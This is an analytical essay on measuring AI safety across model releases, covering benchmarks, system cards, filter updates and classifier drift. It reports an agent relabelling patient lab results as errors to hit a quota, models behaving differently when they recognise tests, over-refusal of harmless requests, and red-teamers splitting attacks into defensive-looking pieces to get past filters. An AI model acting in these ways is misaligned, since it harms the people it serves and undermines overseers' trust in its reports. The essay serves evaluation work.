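*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) uses paired comparisons on real releases. Its benchmark, ODCV-Bench, tests whether an agent breaks ethical, legal or safety rules to reach a target. In one scenario, an agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualify. The model MiniMax-M2.7 called the other 25 patients' lab results "data entry errors" and overwrote them.

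Each of the 40 scenarios has two versions. One version includes an order to reach the target, and the other only makes the target attractive to the agent. Four models score each run from 0 to 5, where 3 or more means an intentional violation. The run's final score is the median, excluding any score a model gives its own run. The misalignment rate is the share of runs with a final score of 3 or more.

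| Family | Versions | Old rate | New rate | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 (11.3 to 34.8) |
| GPT | 5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 (4.9 to 26.2) |
| Qwen, small | 3-30B to 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to 21.2) |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 to 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to 15.0) |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
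| GLM | 4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to 9.3) |
| MiniMax M | 2 to 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to 1.8) |
| Qwen, large | 3-Max to 3.6-Max | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to 9.6) |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to 2.3) |

The rate fell in five families and rose in four, but only the increases for Grok and GPT are clearly more than sampling error. Grok's would remain significant after correcting for nine comparisons. GPT's is borderline, since its interval implies a p-value of roughly 0.006 and the corrected threshold is 0.0056.

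The other seven results don't show that safety was stable. With a non-inferiority margin of 5 points, only Claude, MiniMax and Gemini pass. Kimi, GLM and both Qwen families could each have become more than 5 points worse on safety. Claude's interval is too narrow, though, because its two versions had only one violation between them.

Li and colleagues calculated the intervals by repeatedly drawing 40 scenarios at random from the original 40, with repeats allowed, and comparing both models on the same draw. This keeps the two versions of a scenario together, since they aren't independent. It also shows more clearly whether two models differ than checking whether their separate intervals overlap. The paired difference between Grok 4.20 and Qwen3.6-27B is 19.1 points, with an interval from 5.2 to 32.9, which is entirely above zero even though their separate intervals overlap (48.7% to 76.2%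 for Grok and 30.0% to 57.5% for Qwen).

The judges' severity scores add some information that the rates don't capture. GLM's average severity fell from 1.96 to 0.92, and MiniMax's and Gemini's also fell by more than sampling error. GLM therefore behaved better overall, even though its rate of violations may not have changed.

For two pairs of models that differ in size, we have counts of the runs that became unsafe and the runs that became safe. Going from the 20-billion to the 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss, 10 of 80 runs became unsafe and 4 became safe. Going from Qwen3.6-27B to the larger Max-Preview, 1 became unsafe and 13 became safe. Each pair had 14 changed runs, but the exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.18 for the first pair and 0.002 for the second. The paper calls the first change a substantial regression, but the counts of 10 and 4 are too close to support that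 description.

ODCV-Bench is a limited measure of the tradeoff because it gives a perfect score to an agent that refuses the task on ethical grounds. A release could therefore have a lower misalignment rate because it is more cautious and completes less work. The results also depend heavily on the choice of scenarios, so the releases might have ranked differently on another set of 40. When models checked experimental data for a journal submission, 66.7% of runs were misaligned, compared with 4.5% for a nearly identical task about renewing a research grant.

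### Seventy-two models in a simulated hospital

A larger study found a clearer improvement over time. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 72 models released between January 2024 and April 2026 control of a simulated robot in a patient's room. They sent each model 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm, and 270 harmless rewrites of them. On average, the models violated medical ethics in response to 54.4% of the harmful instructions, and individual models ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%.

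Newer models tended to have fewer violations, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between release date and violation rate. If the data are roughly bell-shaped, the newer of two randomly chosen models would be safer about 72% of the time. Among proprietary models alone, the correlation was −0.40, or about 64% of the time. Many upgrades could therefore make a model less safe even when the trend across the industry is strong.

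Some of the improvement came from size, since larger open-weight models also did better. But among 45 open-weight models, those released one standard deviation later still had violation rates about 13 points lower after adjusting for size. Violation rates fell consistently across Claude and GPT releases but unevenly across Gemini and Qwen releases.

Refusals of harmless instructions (over-refusals) show how much of this was greater strictness. Across all 72 models, violations and over-refusals were almost uncorrelated (−0.10), as in the 21-model refusal audit. But the correlation was −0.89 within the Claude family and −0.82 within Gemini, so the models in these families with the fewest violations tended to refuse the most harmless instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 25.9%, more than other Claude models. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 46.3%, and later Gemini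 releases refused far fewer.

This is some of the best evidence that one company's releases can move along a tradeoff curve even when none is visible across the industry. But it covers only seven models per family, and they differ in size as well as date. The models also ran with extended reasoning turned off where possible, though many customers use it.

### Claude from version 5 to version 5.2

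System cards can show the effect of a single upgrade more closely when they report results for both harmful and benign requests. For the launch of Fable 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic tested several of its models on the same requests. The table converts Anthropic's rates of harmless answers into harmful compliance rates. The API tests used no system prompt, the Claude.ai tests used one, and neither included the filters that run in production.

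| Model | API: harmful compliance | API: over-refusal | Claude.ai: harmful compliance | Claude.ai: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 2.91% | 0.03% | – | – |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% | 0.46% | 0.59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.59% | 0.80% | 1.54% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 0.09% | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0% | 0.47% | 0.34% |

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, so the 0.15-point gap between their harmful compliance rates on the API is probably random variation. The rate rose 2.4 points from Mythos 5 to version 5.1, which has new weights. That rise is about 16 times the gap and more than three times the combined error margins that Anthropic reports. Over-refusal was already so low that it could hardly fall further. On the API, version 5.1 gave almost twice as many harmful answers as Mythos 5 and was barely more willing to answer harmless requests.

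On Claude.ai, Fable 5.1 did slightly better than Fable 5. It gave harmful answers about as often and refused fewer benign requests. The system prompt may have changed along with the weights, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, but it does describe what Claude.ai users got before any filters. Companies that used the API without adding their own safety instructions got a less safe model than before.

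The API regression may be less serious than it appears from the rate. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from requests about illegal drugs. The model tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details. In one case it declined to name an injection dose but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic graded such answers strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use.

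In longer conversations without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 overall but worse on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. Policy experts who read the transcripts found that it sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. But it did better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's automated alignment tests and was also more capable. On programming tasks, it matched or exceeded Fable 5 at roughly half the cost.

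Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, repeated part of this pattern. According to Anthropic, it gave harmless answers slightly less often than Opus 5, again mainly because of its answers about illegal drugs. It improved in conversations about biological weapons and got worse on surveillance and influence operations. As an agent without production filters, it helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model tested and refused malicious ones least often. This looks like a move along the tradeoff curve towards willingness to help. These changes would not have been visible in a single overall safety score.

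A developer can sometimes fix a regression without changing the weights. Fable 5 responded worse than earlier models to some users who discussed suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic largely corrected this by updating the Claude.ai system prompt. API customers don't get that prompt, so the weakness can remain in their products.

Version 5.2 brought another gain in capability. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card on a biology exercise in which graders estimated that the participants' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Such gains also affect safety, because a new release that gives more useful help with harmful requests raises the expected harm even if the harmful compliance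 rate stays the same.

Mythos 5.2 was also more likely to act on signs that it was in a test. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during its behavioural tests and found evidence of this in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the system card offers little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour.

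If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, comparisons between releases could be distorted. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real cases, 5% of tests it doesn't recognise, and 1% of tests it does. If the share of tests it recognises rises from 35% to 43%, its measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 3.6% to 3.3%, although its behaviour in real use is the same. Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether this happened with Mythos 5.2, or even whether recognising tests made it misbehave less or more.

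### Results that depend on the test

Whether an upgrade to an OpenAI or Google model appears safer can depend heavily on the test. GPT models became safer over time in the simulated hospital, but GPT-5.5 broke rules more often than GPT-5.1 in ODCV-Bench. Refusing a harmful order and resisting the temptation to falsify data are different skills, and a release can improve at one while getting worse at the other. OpenAI's own jailbreak tests measure a third skill, and in those GPT-6 Astra refused far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

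*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models with and without jailbreaks. In basic content safety, Gemini 3 Flash Preview resisted harmful requests much better than Gemini 2.5 Flash. But jailbreaks changed the ranking of models considerably. Llama models looked robust to direct requests, but their failure rates rose at least several-fold with jailbreaks. A tester who used only direct requests could approve a release that is much easier to jailbreak than its predecessor.

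### The ChatGPT drift study

An early dispute about changing models concerned the difference between behaviour and capability. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy in judging whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The share of sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered directly also fell, from 21% to 5%.

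Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that all the numbers in the first test were prime, so a model that couldn't recognise primes would score 100% if it always answered "prime" and 0% if it always answered "not prime". The programs often failed because the June version put formatting marks around the code, not because the code was wrong.

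Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added numbers that weren't prime, and accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. The extreme first result was therefore misleading, but the June version did respond worse to that prompt. Finding out whether it had lost the underlying ability would require trying other prompts. For a company whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically, the formatting marks were a real failure even if the model could program as well as before. Safety comparisons also need to distinguish how a model responds to one prompt from what it is able to do, because a release that refuses a question in one wording may still answer it in another.

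### What else breaks a comparison

Developers often replace their tests. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced a new influence operations test with 16 scenarios and ten conversations per scenario. The new test covers subtler manipulation than the old one and counts partial help as harmful. The harder test alone could explain a lower score than in an earlier system card. Routine updates also changed the scores that Anthropic reports for older models, so it is safer to compare models within one system card than to take each model's score from its own card.

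Changing the judge can shift a measured rate as much as changing the model. In ODCV-Bench, GPT-5.5 flagged 4 percentage points more of other models' runs than the other judges did, and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 1.5 points fewer. Switching from Gemini to GPT-5.5 as the only judge could therefore raise a measured rate by about 5 points, which is more than the change between releases in several of the nine model families. Gemini also rated its own runs 5 points more favourably than the other judges did. A developer that changes judges should regrade the old release's answers with the new judge.

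The scoring rule for rerouted requests has to stay the same too. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused or rerouted about 35% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam. Its score would be about 21% if the fallback's answers count and 15% if they don't, based on the pass rates given earlier.

The model tested is sometimes not quite the one released. METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.2 on a snapshot from about seven weeks before launch, and later training may have changed both the model's capability and its safety.

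Releases are also hard to compare on a test when the earlier one already has a perfect score. Fable 5.1 refused none of the benign API requests in Anthropic's test, so, as with XSTest, a later score can only show that a release has become less willing to answer. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in ODCV-Bench, but with only 40 scenarios, the 95% interval for its failure rate on such scenarios extends up to 8.8%. A successor with one or two violations could be equally safe. Testers can keep the old prompts to catch large regressions and add harder ones, as long as they run both releases on both sets.

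### Fine-tuning and quantization

Smaller changes to the weights, such as fine-tuning, need the same tests. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a narrower subject. Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 models fine-tuned for medicine with the general models they came from or corresponded to. The medical models' average violation rate was only 3.4 points lower, and the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.45).

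That average combines improvements and declines. Seven of the 14 fine-tuned models had fewer violations than their counterparts. The UltraMedical models became safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models became less safe. MedGemma, Google's medical model, improved at 27 billion parameters but got worse at 4 billion. A hospital can't assume from the average that its own model is unaffected.

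Fine-tuned models can also react unexpectedly to other safeguards. Nakao and Takemoto changed the prompts of the 17 models with the most violations to include a reminder to be responsible. The models' average violation rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%, and most of them refused harmless instructions to the robot about as often as before. But the small MedGemma went from refusing 7% of these harmless instructions to refusing 96.3%.

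Training for better reasoning may also weaken safety. Tong and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version optimised for long reasoning, was more vulnerable on several measures than the base DeepSeek-V3.2. They take this as support for a tradeoff between safety and performance. But one pair of models can't show that the loss was unavoidable, because the developer may have done less safety training on the reasoning version.

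Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. Rounding the weights slightly changes the model's calculations, and a company could quantize a model without renaming it.

Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that compressed models can keep nearly the same accuracy while many individual answers change, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. The same could happen with safety. Suppose quantization causes 20 new failures on a set of 1,000 harmful prompts and fixes 20 others. The failure rate is unchanged, and McNemar's test shows no difference because it only compares the number of changes in each direction. But if the 20 fixed answers were mildly rude and the 20 new failures explain how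 to build a weapon, the system has become much more dangerous. The tester would have to read the 40 changed answers to find this out.

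## When filters change or stop matching the model

Between June and August 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5's filters three times but kept the model's name and, as far as the announcements show, its weights. Someone who asked the same biology question in June and in late August could get answers from two different models. A filter can also stop matching the model when a company replaces the weights but keeps the filter it built for the old ones.

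### Fable from June to November

| Date in 2026 | Model | Filters | Fallback | New weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Launch filters, plus hidden limits on AI development work | Opus 4.8 | Yes |
| 11 June | Fable 5 | Limits on AI development become visible | Opus 4.8 | No |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | New cybersecurity filter | Opus 4.8 | No |
| 7 August | Fable 5 | New biology filter | Opus 5 for biology | No |
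| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Revised cybersecurity filter, same biology safeguards | Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity | Yes |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Filters remain in both fields | Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology | Yes |

The best-known figure for Fable 5, a fallback in under 5% of sessions, applies only to the first row. Anthropic published it on launch day from early data, before the general public had used the model.

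Fable 5's hidden limits deliberately worsened its answers to some requests about building cutting-edge AI. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) quotes the original system card, which lists three possible methods: changing the prompt, adding a "steering vector" to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction, or using a small set of extra trained weights. With the third method, some requests would in effect reach a different model.

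Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would affect roughly 30% of their requests.

AI researchers protested, and within two days Anthropic changed its policy so that flagged requests would go visibly to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that a visible filter has to be more robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false alarms. A spokesperson warned that users might see more false alarms as the company refined the filters (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

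This change also affects what a fallback count measures. The hidden limits didn't trigger a fallback, so the count would have risen after 11 June even if the filter had flagged the same requests.

When the US export controls ended, Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new cybersecurity filter, which blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic didn't say how many more.

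The August update instead narrowed the biology filter. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company had launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked because narrowing the filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It then rewrote the rules for what the filter should block, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the filter on new data. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help with everyday health questions, biology lessons and more clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

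The biology fallback also changed. At launch, Claude's apps sent flagged requests to "the most recent Claude Opus model", which was Opus 4.8. By 7 August, flagged biology requests went to Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes Opus 5 as better than Fable 5 at many tasks. A false alarm could therefore reduce the quality of a user's answer less than before, even if the filter stayed the same. A stronger fallback might also give more help to someone with harmful aims, although Anthropic says Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 in biology.

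OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol also changed between the UK AI Security Institute's tests and FAR.AI's, although the model's name stayed the same.

### A test with 120 exam questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned and undated report, describes an outside test of the early biology filter. The testers took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a general knowledge test. They sent each question to Fable 5 in a separate Claude Code session and asked for only the letter of the right answer. They then did the same with Opus 4.8.

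| Subject | Blocked for Fable 5 | Blocked for Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 0 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 0 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 0 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 0 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 | 0 |
| Total | 43 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how long the body takes to restore phosphocreatine, an energy source in muscles, after intense exercise. A filter this strict fits Anthropic's description of the launch settings much better than its description of the August settings, so the test was probably run before the update.

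The overall rate was 36%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 28% to 45%. That interval applies to exam questions with the same mix of subjects, not to ordinary use. The testers chose equal numbers of questions from each subject, which is a good way to find where a filter makes mistakes. But half of the questions therefore came from biology, chemistry, medicine or virology, and all the blocks were in that half.

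A user's block rate depends on their mix of requests. Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 60 questions in the four affected subjects, or 72%. If those subjects make up 2% of a user's requests and the filter never blocks the rest, their overall block rate is 0.02 × 72%, or 1.4%. For a medical student with 80% of requests in those subjects, it is 57%.

Even the 1.4% estimate depends on real requests resembling exam questions and on the filter never blocking the other subjects. The filter blocked none of the 60 questions in those subjects, but the true rate could still be as high as 6%, which would raise the first user's overall rate to about 7%. The test is therefore a less useful guide to ordinary use than Anthropic's own figure, but a much more useful one for biology students.

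Some of the blocks were expected. The testers included virology because they assumed the filter would target it, and Anthropic still treats it as a dual-use subject. They also expected the filter to target computer security. Without these two subjects, the filter blocked 32 of 90 questions, which is again 36%.

The filter blocked all 15 high-school biology questions and 11 of 15 virology questions. The testers also conclude that it blocks high-school biology more than virology, but a difference that large would occur by chance about 10% of the time, so this isn't established. The 15 blocks are still strong evidence that the filter blocks at least 80% of similar high-school biology questions.

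In Claude Code, a blocked question produced an error message instead of an answer from a fallback. The testers warn that one such error can stop a larger job shared by several agents. They also warn that Anthropic could adjust the filter at any time, so the rates apply only to the filter as it was configured when they tested it.

### What a percentage cut leaves out

The update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, but the starting rate is unpublished. If fallbacks of all kinds still occurred in under 5% of sessions before the update, and all of them were for biology, the update prevented fallbacks in fewer than 4.3% of sessions (0.85 × 5%). If biology accounted for only a tenth of them, that figure drops to 0.43%. The same 85% cut could therefore represent benefits to the average user that differ tenfold.

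The percentage is also an average over different kinds of request. Suppose 900 of 1,000 fallbacks at launch were for everyday health and school questions and 100 were for professional research. If the new filter leaves 60 of the first group and 90 of the second, the total falls by 85%, but researchers see a fall of only 10%. Blocks on the exam questions would probably fall by less than 85% too. If the August filter still blocks the same 11 virology questions, it can have removed at most 32 of the 43 blocks, or 74%.

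Anthropic counted all fallbacks, including correct ones. If the new filter still catches every harmful or dual-use request that the old one caught, those requests made up at most 15% of the fallbacks at launch, and the other 85% or more were biology requests that Anthropic now considers acceptable. But if they made up 25%, the new filter must miss at least 40% of them (10 out of every 25).

The most important missing figure is therefore the number of harmful requests that get through. Anthropic checked that the new filter "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research biology, but gave no rate for either filter. Suppose a tester has 10,000 benign biology requests and 100 harmful ones.

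| Filter | Benign requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Launch filter | 9,000 | 1 |
| Launch filter with a higher threshold | 1,350 | 30 |
| New filter, if better | 1,350 | 3 |
| New filter, if only looser | 1,350 | 30 |

All three alternatives to the launch filter cut false alarms by 85%, so only the last column distinguishes a better filter from a looser one. The better filter in this example still misses more harmful requests than the launch filter did, because the developer used most of the improvement to reduce false alarms.

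Anthropic describes both kinds of change. It says the new filter is better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones, and its diagram shows the boundary moving so that more requests get through. Retraining on more detailed rules probably did make the filter more accurate, but the announcement doesn't give enough information to determine how much of the 85% came from that improvement.

The July announcement left out the opposite half of the comparison, the number of extra false alarms.

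### Version 5.1 and the change in policy

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, has 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

The biology figure is probably the 85% cut from August, reported again, because Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. If it were a second 85% cut, 1,000 fallbacks at launch would have fallen to 150 in August and about 23 in September. A reader who doesn't know the baseline could misjudge the number of fallbacks by a factor of nearly seven.

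The baseline matters for the cybersecurity figure too, because the July filter had increased false alarms. If the filters intervened in 1% of sessions in June, 2% in July and 0.8% in September, the September rate would be 60% lower than July's but only 20% lower than June's.

New weights can also change the number of interventions per session. If an agent makes 200 requests in a session and the filter flags 0.5% of them, the average is one intervention. A new model that finishes the same work in 100 requests would halve that average, even with the same filter. This may have contributed to the fall, since Fable 5.1 matched or exceeded Fable 5 on programming tasks at about half the cost.

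Separating the two effects requires testing each filter with each set of weights. In this made-up example, the numbers are average interventions per session.

| | Old filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| New weights | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Users who move from the old system to the new one see 60% fewer interventions. Changing only the filter reduces interventions by 50%, and changing only the weights reduces them by 20%. If the filter reads only text, a developer can measure the effect of changing only the filter without running the old model again, by passing its recorded conversations through both filters.

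Anthropic also changed what the cybersecurity filter is supposed to block. Fable 5.1 lets everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, because attackers more often have to work without the source. If 40% of earlier interventions had been about source code, permitting that work would have eliminated them without making the filter any better at recognising harm. The wider safety margin in version 5.1 would have increased the number of interventions.

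Anthropic had trained the July filter to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities the way the Amazon researchers had gotten it to. Two months later, as part of the same decision, Anthropic allowed much of that kind of work. A tester who compared the July and September filters on the Amazon requests might mistake this rule change for a failure of the safeguards.

The evidence that the filter also improved is stronger for version 5.1 than for the August update, because Anthropic tested both how well the filters caught harmful requests and how often they blocked harmless ones. Fable 5.1's filters reached the top of Anthropic's test of harmful cybersecurity requests. They also blocked far fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's filters did, though more than Opus 5's. In another test, an automated attacker could make up to 400 calls to the model and go back to an earlier point whenever a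 filter blocked it. The attacker was about as successful against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5.

A filter that had only become looser would probably have done worse on at least one harmful-use test. But a perfect score can't show whether a filter's miss rate has risen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The test also uses the current policy's definition of harm, so a request that Anthropic has since decided to allow can't count as a miss.

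Outside testers found a weakness that neither error rate measures well. In about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests, Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 and couldn't build a complete exploit with it alone. But in four sessions, its testers split the work into pieces that looked defensive or educational, and a less capable model supplied the parts that turned them into an attack. Anthropic expects less capable models could have produced similar results on their own. If so, blocking the pieces would have caused many false alarms and gained little.

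By version 5.2, the main model had improved again, but flagged cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8. As a result, users lose more performance when a security request is wrongly flagged than they did in June.

### A fixed filter under new weights

Some filters read the text of requests and answers. Others, called probes, read the lists of numbers that the main model uses internally to represent text. A probe learns which patterns in those numbers tend to go with harmful requests. Probes need little computation because the main model has already calculated the numbers. But when a developer retrains the main model, the same text may produce different numbers, and a probe trained on the old ones may misclassify requests.

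Fable's cybersecurity safeguards use both kinds of filter. SC Media reported at the launch of Fable 5 that the first stage screened the model's internal activity and the second used a classifier. Similarly, in Fable 5.1, a probe screens all traffic and sends anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, which decides whether to block it based partly on the probe's result.

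Suppose the probe sends 98% of harmful exchanges to the second classifier, which catches 97% of those, so the system catches about 95% overall. If new model weights cause the probe to send only 50%, the system catches 48.5%, even though the second classifier is unchanged. The probe might also send fewer benign exchanges, so users would see fewer fallbacks and could mistake the failure for an improvement. Fable 5.1's results on harmful requests make such a failure very unlikely for that model.

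#### The embedding drift study

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated what might happen to a filter of this kind after an update:

1. They took 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and fed them to two Qwen models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.
2. For each comment, they recorded the model's embedding, a list of 896 or 1,024 numbers that represents the text. They scaled each embedding to a length of 1.
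3. They trained a simple classifier on 7,000 of the embeddings. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the comment toxic if the total passes a threshold.
4. They added random noise to the embeddings of 2,000 other comments, rescaled them to a length of 1, and ran the same classifier on them.

Without noise, the area under the classifier's ROC curve was between 0.85 and 0.90. With noise of 0.028, it fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. Noise below 0.01 reduced the area by less than 5%, but noise above 0.02 left the classifier near chance.

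The classifier's accuracy fell to 51.7%, but its average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and it made 72% of its errors with confidence above 80%. A company that monitored only average confidence could easily miss such a failure. To detect it, the company would have to test the classifier on examples with known labels.

Sahoo and colleagues describe noise of 0.02 as 2% of the embedding's length, or a turn of about 1 degree. Their formula implies a much larger change, because it adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every one of the 896 numbers. The total length of the noise is then about

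0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60,

which is 60% of the embedding's length and turns it by about 31 degrees. If the experiment followed the formula, the classifier failed after a drastic change, not a tiny one. Noise of 0.01 would be about 30% of the length, and the classifier survived that with little loss.

Their explanation for the sudden failure has a problem too. They calculate a signal-to-noise ratio of

1/(896 × 0.02²) ≈ 2.8

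and argue that classification falls to chance below a ratio of about 3. In their formula, this corresponds to a typical score of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. Noise of that size would reverse only about 5% of typical decisions, so it can't explain a fall to chance.

In another version of the experiment, they added the same vector to every embedding. Here 0.02 does mean 2% of the length. They report that the area under the curve fell to about 0.5 at the largest shifts. This is puzzling, because adding the same vector moves all the classifier's scores by nearly the same amount. That can push many comments over the threshold but should hardly change their ranking, which is all the area under the curve measures.

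The study also compared the smaller model, which had no instruction training, with the larger, instruction-trained one. The larger model's embeddings separated toxic and safe comments less clearly, which Sahoo and colleagues attribute to the training that makes models follow instructions and behave well. Since the models also differ in size, the comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

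The main limitation of Sahoo and colleagues' study is that the drift was artificial, so their results don't show that a typical update would break a probe. They list the size of the drift in real updates as an open question. A direct test would train a probe on one release and run it on the next, with the same labelled requests. Until someone does this for the system in question, their advice to retrain such classifiers with every update is sensible, because retraining a simple probe takes little compute.

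#### Filters that read text

A filter that reads text has its own weights, so retraining the main model doesn't change them. If the filter reads only requests, it will give the same request the same score before and after the update. The drift in the study therefore doesn't apply to it directly.

A filter that reads answers can still become less accurate when a new release writes differently. Anthropic found, for example, that Mythos 5's written reasoning was denser and had more jargon than that of earlier models. A filter trained on plainer text might miss harmful content in that style or flag harmless technical writing. The developer can measure this by comparing the filter's decisions with human labels on a sample of the new model's answers.

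The filter may also be too loose for the new model even if its error rates don't change. If harmful answers from the new release do twice as much damage, the filter has to miss half as many of them to keep expected harm the same, so the developer has to improve the filter or make it stricter.

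## How much test evidence survives an update

Suppose a system answers 10,000 test requests without a safety failure. By the rule of three, it probably fails on fewer than 3 in 10,000 such requests. If its developer then retrains the weights, users get an untested system, because the test results came from the earlier version.

Zhao ties every reliability claim to one frozen configuration, which includes the weights, the system prompt, the filters, the documents the system can look up, the settings that control how random its answers are, and the rules that decide which model handles a request. A claim can also stop holding when users start asking for different things, even if the system hasn't changed.

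Taken strictly, this would mean restarting all testing after every change. Safety engineers try to avoid that by working out which parts of a system a change could affect and calculating how much an old record still counts.

### What engineers retest

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant in an emergency. IEC (1997), a draft of the software part of the first edition, treats every change to software as a modification, never as maintenance. Replacing a valve with one of the same type restores a plant to its tested state, but changing a program creates a new one that nobody has tested.

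CASS (2024), a checklist for assessors who apply the standard, covers these steps:

1. The developer writes a request that states the reason for the change, its scope and the hazards it could affect.
2. An impact analysis identifies the parts of the software that will change and the stage of development to which the work must return.
3. Someone with the authority to do so approves the change.
4. Engineers recheck the changed modules, any other modules the change affects, and the complete system.

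The 1997 draft recommends that the amount of rechecking depend on the safety integrity level, which runs from 1 to 4 and is highest for the most critical functions.

| Check | Level 1 | Level 2 | Levels 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact analysis | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Recheck changed modules | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Recheck affected modules | Ordinary | Strong | Strong |
| Revalidate the complete system | None | Ordinary | Strong |

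This approach saves work only when engineers can tell which modules a change doesn't affect. A developer who changes a text filter can focus testing on the filter and on what happens to the requests it flags, because the main model's weights are the same. Retraining the main model can change any of its answers, so the impact analysis would lead engineers to test the whole system, even at level 1.

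According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, the standard also restricts records from past use, accepting them only for an identical system under identical conditions. They consider this too harsh, because small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability. The old record is still relevant after such a change, but less so, and the hard part is working out how much less.

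### Counting old evidence conservatively

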